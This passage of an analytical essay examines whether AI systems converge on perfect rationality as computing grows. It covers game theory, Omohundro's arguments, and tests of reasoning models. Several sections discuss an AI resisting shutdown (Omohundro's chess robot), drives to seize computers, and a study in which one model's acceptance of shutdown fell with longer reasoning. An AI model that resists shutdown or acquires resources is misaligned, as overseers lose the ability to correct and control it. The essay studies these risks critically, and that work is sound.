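People can gain from simplicity in a similar way. In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2015) analyse the strategic advantages of using the same rule of thumb in different games when an opponent may observe this.

### Games in which computing has a price

In the models of Neyman and Ben-Porath, players have a fixed amount of memory. In Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), each player instead chooses a program, and the payoff depends on the moves and on the program's complexity, which may be its running time, memory use or length. The payoff may also depend on the complexity of the other players' programs, for instance if a player only needs a faster program than the rival's.

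In one of their examples, a single player must decide whether a large random number is prime. A correct answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one costs 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1. Calculating the answer is worthwhile only if it costs less than a dollar. As computing gets cheaper, the best program eventually answers correctly, in line with the convergence claim.

Their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has rewards of 3 for mutual cooperation, −3 for mutual defection, and 5 and −5 when only one player defects. The program sees the opponent's last move without having to store it, so tit for tat needs no memory. Rewards in round $m$ count $\delta^m$ as much as undiscounted ones, and any program that uses memory pays at least $\alpha$. Defecting only in the last round $N$ gains $2\delta^N$ but requires counting, so it doesn't pay if

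$$\alpha \ge 2\delta^N.$$

Halpern and Pass prove that tit for tat is then an equilibrium, provided that $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and the game has more than two rounds. With $\delta = 0.9$ and a memory penalty of 0.01, this covers all games of 51 rounds or more. For a game of 100 rounds, the penalty has to be at least about 0.00005. If it falls below that while the game stays the same length, counting rounds becomes worthwhile and tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium. They propose testing whether people also find counting burdensome by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether they behave differently.

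Halpern and Pass also show that an equilibrium may not exist. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. They subtract 1 from a player's payoff if its program always plays the same move, and 2 if the program randomises. A randomising program can't be a best reply, because at least one of its moves does as well on average as the mixture, and always playing that move has a smaller deduction. In an equilibrium, each program would therefore always play one move, but then at least one player could do better by switching to the move that beats the opponent's, so no equilibrium exists. The same argument holds for any extra deduction for randomising, however small. Without deductions for computing, the game has an equilibrium in which both players choose each move with probability one third.

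The argument against an equilibrium also works without a separate charge for randomising. Suppose programs are charged only for steps after the first 10,000, and they randomise by tossing a fair coin. A program that always stops within $T$ tosses can produce only probabilities of the form $m/2^T$, never exactly one third. Any program that does produce one third must therefore sometimes run past 10,000 steps and incur the charge.

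As the penalty for computation shrinks, the players get ever closer to the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, although no exact equilibrium exists while the penalty is positive. Halpern and Pass suggest tossing a coin twice, assigning rock, paper and scissors to three of the four results, and tossing again if both land tails. A program that stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock is so close to uniform that an opponent gains less than 10<sup>−3000</sup> per game by always playing paper. Halpern and Pass also show that an equilibrium does exist under conditions such as randomising without a penalty. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality* attaches a penalty to each strategy in zero-sum games and finds that simple learning rules still lead to equilibrium.

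### What counts as perfect rationality among other agents

Perfect rationality is defined for a given environment, so if the environment includes Ann, we must specify what she does for the definition to have a meaning. Bob's perfectly rational score in the ten-round game could be defined in three ways. If Ann's existing strategy is fixed, Bob's best reply scores 29. If both players have unlimited computing power and play an equilibrium, each scores 10. If the environment also includes Ann's response to Bob's machine, and Bob can choose his machine, he does best to keep the small one and score 27.

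The problem is worse if players can read each other's programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge discuss Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 idea of having each player submit a program that can examine the other's. Suppose Ann and Bob play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each gets 3 points. If either submitted a different program, the opponent's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1 point. The two programs are therefore an equilibrium, even with unlimited computing power.

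Suppose Bob replaces his program with a faster one that gives the same output for every input. His new program still cooperates when it receives the text of Ann's program, but Ann's program receives a different text and defects, so Bob gets 0. Bob's two programs have the same agent function but receive different scores, which is impossible in Russell and Subramanian's framework.

A good reply is that these results concern equilibria between players, whereas the convergence claim concerns one agent's best response. In each equilibrium above, each player's program is the best that their machine can run against the other player's strategy. If Ann's strategy is fixed, Bob's best score never falls as his memory grows. Upgrading lowers his payoff only if Ann changes her strategy, which changes his environment and so violates the first condition of the proof. Russell and Subramanian describe Neyman's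 theorem as "essentially a bounded optimality result" because it moves the choice from actions to programs. But their own definition involves a single designer who already knows the environment, while Neyman's theorem involves two designers who each need to know what the other will choose.

The reply preserves the theorem but limits its use. Anyone who uses the theorem to justify buying a faster machine has to assume that nobody else will respond to the purchase. That may be reasonable for a mail sorter, since letters arrive at the same rate whatever machine reads them. A trading company that bought its machine in secret could assume the same, but only until its rivals noticed a change in its trading.

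## What the convergence claim shows about trained AI systems

The designers in the earlier sections know the task and choose a program to suit it. AI companies instead train neural networks, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until the network scores well on a large set of examples. Some writers on AI safety expect trained systems to approach perfect rationality as computing power grows. They consider this dangerous because a system that maximises the wrong utility function very well could do great harm. Reaching that conclusion from the convergence theorem requires three premises.

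1. Training finds roughly the best program that the hardware can run.
2. The environment stays fixed while the hardware improves.
3. A program that comes close to the top score on the designer's utility function has a goal and maximises it.

The first two premises imply that trained systems will eventually score almost as high as a perfectly rational agent. The third premise lets us infer a motive from a high score.

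### Omohundro's progression

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro comes closest to holding all three premises. He predicted in 2008 that AI systems able to improve themselves would try to approximate rational economic behaviour, meaning expected utility maximisation, and that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification (Omohundro, 2008).

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, argues that the pressure towards rationality comes from designers. His example is Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, which uses two 50,000-dollar missiles for each interception. The target is often a rocket worth a few hundred dollars that may land in a field, so the control system has to weigh the expected harm against the expected cost. Suppose that interceptions succeed nine times in ten and that a rocket has a 1 per cent chance of causing 5 million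 dollars of damage. Firing prevents 45,000 dollars of expected damage and costs 100,000 dollars, so the best system lets the rocket land. Because lives depend on such decisions, designers have a strong motive to make them as close to optimal as they can.

Trained AI systems cannot reach perfect rationality by direct calculation. Calculating the rational action this way takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ computing steps, where $S$ is the number of possible sensations, $A$ the number of possible actions and $N$ the number of time steps. If all three are 10, that is 10<sup>21</sup> computing steps. Omohundro therefore defines "rationally shaped" systems, which approximate fully rational action as well as their computing resources allow. This is very close to bounded optimality. As resources increase, he writes, the best design progresses from fixed responses to learning, memory, deliberation,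 reasoning about its own reasoning, self-improvement and finally full rationality.

Omohundro (2011), in *Minds Making Minds*, a set of slides, gives example tasks for the early stages. If food always lies to the left and electric shocks to the right, an agent that always moves left is optimal. If an agent must choose between two levers with unknown chances of paying out, the best design has to learn. He ranks tasks by the time and memory that the simplest optimal agent needs, and he draws separate curves of utility against resources for simple and complex environments. He expects additional resources to matter less and less in most cases. (The recitation task, where the last ten bits of memory bring nearly all the value, is an exception.)

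The slides contain versions of premises 1 and 3. The version of premise 1, which Omohundro labels a conjecture, is that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind for their computing resources. The version of premise 3 is about a chess robot whose utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. Because the robot plays no chess when it is off, Omohundro concludes that it will resist being turned off.

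The forum post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* names this family of views and attributes it to Omohundro and, more tentatively, to the research institute MIRI. Its author objects that the argument assumes an AI that already has a certain level of rationality. The thermostat made of bent metal, for example, would score higher with a better design, but nothing in it looks for one. Something else has to improve it, and for trained systems that is the training procedure.

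### Whether training finds the best program

For a trained program $l$ on machine $M$, the shortfall from perfect rationality has two parts:

$$V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \big[V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E}) - B(M)\big] + \big[B(M) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E})\big]$$

The first bracket is the gap to perfect rationality, which the convergence theorem shows shrinks as computing power grows. The second is the loss from training not finding the best program. The theorem does not cover this loss, and Premise 1 is that it is small.

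Theorem 7 of the 1995 paper, the bound for a designer who learns rules from examples, is a result of this kind. It limits the second bracket to $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$, the error in the learned rules plus twice the error in the estimates of their quality. The proof compares the designer's program $l$ with another sequence $s$, which consists of the learned rules that have the same running times as the rules in the best program. Write $\hat V$ for a value calculated from the estimated qualities. Then

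$$V(s) \ge B(M) - \epsilon, \qquad \hat V(s) \ge V(s) - \epsilon_q, \qquad \hat V(l) \ge \hat V(s), \qquad V(l) \ge \hat V(l) - \epsilon_q.$$

The first inequality holds because a sequence's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules. The third holds because the designer chose $l$ as the sequence with the highest estimated value. Chaining the four inequalities gives the result.

The printed proof slightly overstates the probability that its guarantee holds. It counts only the rules in the best sequence, but the last inequality also requires accurate estimates for the rules the designer chooses, which could be any of them. The mail-sorter simulations used 40 running times. If each estimate has a 1 per cent risk of missing its margin, correcting the proof lowers the guaranteed probability for a best sequence of five rules from 0.9 to 0.55. Using more examples for each estimate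 raises it again.

The theorem compares the learned rule only with the best one in a given class, so it makes no assumption about what the correct rule looks like. It does assume that the learner gets close to the best rule in that class and that the designer can calculate the best sequence from the estimates. Neither assumption carries over to today's large networks. The usual training method changes the network's numbers a little at a time in the direction that reduces its errors, and nobody has proved that this ends near the best network of that size.

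Another obstacle is that the theorem requires a stationary environment, a condition Russell and Subramanian found too restrictive. If a mail sorter learns to read untidy handwriting and people respond by writing less carefully, the guarantee covers only the kind of letters they sent before. The theorem also assumes that each episode ends with an action that is scored immediately. This excludes most long tasks, and Russell and Subramanian hoped to drop the assumption.

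### When longer reasoning lowers the score

One can test premise 1 by giving a trained system more computation. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer, so they use more computation when they reason for longer. The best program for a machine never does worse with more time, so if a model's score on a test falls as its reasoning gets longer, some other program on the same hardware would do better on that test.

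Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning can make models less accurate. For example, they told a model that someone has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability statements or computer code, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80 per cent when it was code. In another version, they phrased a trivial question like a famous paradox. OpenAI's o3 often did better when they added more distractions, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

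In another test, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predict grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. Without examples, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning grew longer. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues ran each experiment in two ways. They either asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning, or let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The largest drop in accuracy, from 70 to 30 per cent for DeepSeek R1 on the counting task, came from the second method and did not appear with the first. Long answers may therefore be partly a symptom of confusion, in which case the extra computation does not cause the errors.

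The results depend on the task and the model. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, and o3 improved with longer reasoning on the version with code when the experimenters set its reasoning budget. All nine models are more than a year old. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. A bounded-optimal program can fail on particular inputs if it does well on average, as in King's example of the scrambled string. The tests show that the models fall short of the best program for these tasks, but they don't measure how much value the models lose across everything people use them for.

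The problem also occurs on more ordinary questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning does not help, and can hurt, on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the network never stored, so we should expect little gain, but the best program would at least not get worse with more reasoning.

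Different training can remove the harm from longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and a model with standard training fluctuated without a clear benefit. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, at only 35 to 40 tokens. The harm therefore came from the training, but premise 1 has to hold for the training that companies actually use.

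### Dividing one budget among several problems

Bounded optimality also requires a program to stop thinking when the expected benefit of more thinking no longer justifies the time it takes. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking in reasoning models as a failure to stop in time, and adds a controller that decides whether the model should continue. If such a controller improves a model, the model was not bounded optimal on its own.

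The test is harder when several problems share one budget, because tokens spent on one can't be spent on the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each with a single token budget. The models could see how many points each question was worth. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship between a feature of the questions and the tokens they received, and a negative correlation means that questions with a higher value of that feature received fewer tokens.

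| Exam length | Correlation of tokens with position in the exam | With difficulty | With points | Share of questions that the five open-weight models really worked on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 10 questions | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 | 61% |
| 20 questions | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less and less effort into the later ones. Telling them to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but didn't lead them to favour valuable questions.

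Suppose a model has enough tokens to solve 8 of 20 questions, all of which take equally long, and each is worth a random whole number of points from 1 to 15. Answering the questions in order earns 64 points on average. Answering the eight most valuable earns about 98, and the model only has to read the list to find them.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models divide a limited budget among several problems. They grouped problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning into contests of six, and set the budget at 20 or 80 per cent of what the model used when it had no limit. They also ran each model on every problem alone, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the success rates to calculate the best division of the budget in hindsight. They tested eight models, and their main comparison covers six of them, in 72 combinations of model,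 subject, budget and access to tools. The calculated division beat the model's own in 71 of these and tied in the other.

Part of that margin comes from luck. A model whose true success rate on a problem is 50 per cent has a 19 per cent chance of succeeding in at least four of five runs. The calculation therefore tends to select problems whose measured success rates are too high, and it counts them at those rates, which is the same error that $2\epsilon_q$ allows for in Theorem 7. The failures that Wang and colleagues classified are better evidence. Under tight budgets, models most often missed problems they could solve because they had spent the budget on others, while under looser budgets they more often stopped after partial progress. Simple fixed rules for dividing the budget sometimes did better than the model, but no rule worked best in every subject.

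Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach the opposite conclusion, that resource-rational behaviour emerges from longer reasoning by itself. In each of their 3,000 problems, a model has to find which two of several variables determine an outcome, given the results of some trials. It can test one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out. The models tended to switch from testing to eliminating as the number of variables grew, although nobody had rewarded them for saving computation.

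This is weaker evidence than they suggest. Their best statistical model of the switch has a pseudo-R² of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means that task size does not help predict the choice. They also say that the models eliminate less under an XOR function, where the outcome is positive if exactly one of the two variables is on, because a single trial rules out few pairs. But if the variables are on or off at random, a trial rules out on average half of the wrong pairs under XOR and three eighths under AND, where both variables must be on. Elimination is quicker under AND only if the solver starts with the rare positive trials, each of which rules out three quarters of the wrong pairs. Choosing a good strategy for one problem is also a different skill from weighing that problem against five others.

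### Tests that fill up and tests that start again

Premise 2 seems to fit what has happened to AI tests. The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people find manageable and AI systems have found hard. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026, which cut the failure rate by a factor of 13. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. The best score was 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

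Each test has correct answers and stays the same, so it resembles a fixed environment in which the gap to perfect rationality closes. Scores start low on each new test because the environment has changed. Even if all the scores reached 100 per cent, they could not show convergence to perfect rationality in general.

The records are also weak evidence about computing power, because companies changed their training methods, their data and the software around the model between records, as well as the amount of computing. The last record shows how much the software can matter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation ran the model on the same day with two harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to the test. The model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what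 the model keeps in view. The comparison doesn't isolate software perfectly, because the two harnesses may lead the model to do different amounts of computing. But a different model or a new generation of chips cannot explain the 37-point difference.

Better software shrinks the second bracket and better hardware shrinks the first, but a test score measures only their sum. This makes it hard to use such records to support the whole argument. If the gains came mostly from better methods on similar hardware, earlier training had not found anything close to the best program, and premise 1 was false at the time. If they came mostly from hardware, premise 1 may have been true, but the scores don't establish this. One could separate the two effects by keeping the method fixed and varying only the computing power, as Jones did with Hex.

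Outside tests, the environment rarely stays fixed. Users bring harder work to better systems, other companies respond, and if the big world hypothesis is right, the world is too large for any agent to master. The task can also change while the system is working on it. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026), which traces its subject back to Russell and Subramanian, examines how a system should divide its computing when the request is still changing and earlier results may go out of date.

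Omohundro's own prediction gives another reason to doubt premise 2. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that more resources usually allow better outcomes, so rational systems will develop subgoals of acquiring them. If a system acquired computers this way, it would affect everyone who had been using them. They would respond, as Ann responded to Bob's upgrade, so a theorem about fixed environments would no longer apply.

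### A top score without a goal

Premise 3 goes well beyond the 1995 definitions, in which the utility function is part of the designer's problem and need not appear in the program. For example, the agent in Omohundro's simplest example always moves left, which is perfectly rational in its little world, but it would keep moving left if someone swapped the food and the shocks.

The lookup table from the convergence proof illustrates the same point for any task. Consider a chess robot that could play 1,000 games and is scored by the share it wins. In one environment in a thousand, someone tries to switch it off halfway through, and it can prevent this without giving up any games. The perfectly rational agent function prevents the shutdown, so a table that copies the function does too. The table would keep the robot running as effectively as a planner whose goal was to win at chess, even though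 the table doesn't compare outcomes or represent a goal.

Premise 3 is therefore unnecessary for bad behaviour in situations that the designer's task includes, but it matters in situations the task leaves out. If nobody ever reaches for the switch in the task environment, the table has no entry for that event and does whatever its designer wrote for missing entries. A planner that represents the goal of winning games, and can work out what the switch does, would still resist. We cannot tell from a high score in the original environments which of the two we have.

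As with the skipped precaution in an earlier section, the score is also a poor guide to behavior in rare events. If the perfectly rational robot wins every game, a robot that always allows the shutdown loses half its score in one environment in a thousand, which lowers its average by 0.0005. The best program therefore need not resist shutdown until the gap between its average score and the perfectly rational robot's is smaller than 0.0005.

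Writers who share Omohundro's general view sometimes make a weaker claim. *Standard agent*, a reference page on LessWrong, accepts that limited agents cannot literally maximise expected utility except in very simple cases. It points to arguments that sufficiently optimised agents will *appear* coherent, meaning that an observer could describe their behaviour with one consistent set of preferences. The table could also appear coherent in this sense.

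Limited computing can even favour a program with conflicting goals. *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (Livnat and Pippenger, 2006) showed this mathematically for brains with limited computing capacity that serve a single purpose. For example, a cleaning robot might have one rule that drives it towards dirt and another that drives it away from the edge of the stairs. When dirt lies near the edge, the rules conflict and the robot hovers instead of cleaning. A planner would clean carefully along the edge, but the robot may lack the memory for planning. If only 1 per cent of the dirt lies near an edge, the two rules lose at most 1 per cent of the score, and they may be the best program that fits in the robot's memory. Each rule on its own looks like an agent with a goal, but the robot as a whole does not pursue either goal consistently.

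Livnat and Pippenger's result doesn't contradict convergence, because it depends on computing power being limited. It applies to machines that still fall short of perfect rationality, which for hard tasks means every machine anyone is likely to build.

### The case for general search

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that nobody will build the table. A real program has to be compact, and compact programs that handle many tasks may need general search, which means working out the consequences of possible actions and choosing by how well each serves a goal. In his slides, Omohundro makes this case for an agent that might face any of several complex environments. He writes that the best representation is a formal specification combined with deliberative search, because the agent can then store compressed models and unfold the one it needs.

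A search program can need far less memory than a table. The one-bit agent with 20 steps needs a table of 2,097,150 entries for a single task. If its first percept specifies which of 1,000 goals to pursue, and the best actions differ from goal to goal, the table needs about 2 billion entries. A search program needs only about ten extra bits to store the goal, provided that it already has a model of the environment and a general way to score outcomes. The theorem in *General agents need world models* supports a similar conclusion.

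This reply makes premise 3 plausible for systems that do many kinds of work, but it has two weaknesses. The pressure towards compact programs comes from limited memory, and the convergence claim concerns what happens as that limit goes away. With enough memory, the table and the search program score the same, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. (Training might still favour compact programs, but that would be a fact about training.)

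The other weakness concerns the goal of the search. During training, a chess program that searches for wins and one that searches for captures might score almost equally well if winning and capturing nearly always go together. They would play differently in a position where a sacrifice wins. Bostrom (2012) defends a general version of this point, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on which final goals it can have. If he is right, a high score is evidence of ability but only indirect evidence of the program's goal.

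### Better than people, short of perfect

Worry about powerful AI does not depend on the claim about near-perfect maximisers, because a system may only need to outperform the people trying to control it to be dangerous. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that rationally shaped systems still show all the problematic drives if they are sufficiently powerful. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with a wide range of final goals pursue similar intermediate ones, also requires only a sufficient level of intelligence.

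The Elo ratings from the Hex experiments show that a machine can beat strong human players while still being far from perfect play. If perfect play is rated 0, a strong human player −1,500 and a machine −1,000, the machine would win only about 3 games in 1,000 against a perfect player, but about 95 per cent of its games against the human. At the rate Jones measured, it would need roughly a hundred times as much training compute to reach perfect play.

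This version of the argument depends on how well systems do against people at particular tasks and doesn't use the convergence theorem. We can measure that performance without knowing what a perfectly rational agent would score. The argument still needs something like premise 3. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without resisting anyone, because a program that only chooses chess moves has no means of resisting and no model of the people around it.

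The convergence theorem also weakens the argument for one of Omohundro's drives. In a fixed environment, the gap between an agent's score and the perfectly rational score is the most that additional computing could add. An agent with a gap of 0.001 would gain at most 0.001 by taking over every computer in the world, if it used them only to think. The slides include a related remark that every limited AI will want to improve itself, while fully rational systems have no need to. On this reasoning, a system has the strongest incentive to seize computers for thinking when it is well short of perfect but good enough to succeed. The incentive to seize other resources need not fade. For example, the chess robot could use them to play more games if its utility function counts every game.

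In one test that bears on such drives, Gema and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off and varied the length of their reasoning. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning got longer. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 per cent. If longer reasoning led every capable system towards self-preservation, the share should have fallen for all three. But a model's answer about a hypothetical shutdown may not predict what it does when it can prevent a real one.

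Omohundro's safety proposal uses the gap between a capable system and a perfectly rational one. In the slides he suggests "controlled irrationality", which means building limits into a system even though they lower its score. For example, a program might run only on specified hardware or reliably shut down under specified conditions, with a formal proof that it will. A guaranteed off switch would lower the score of the chess robot above by 0.0005. Designers competing for the highest score have a reason to leave it out, but the loss is so small that a customer or regulator could easily insist on the switch.
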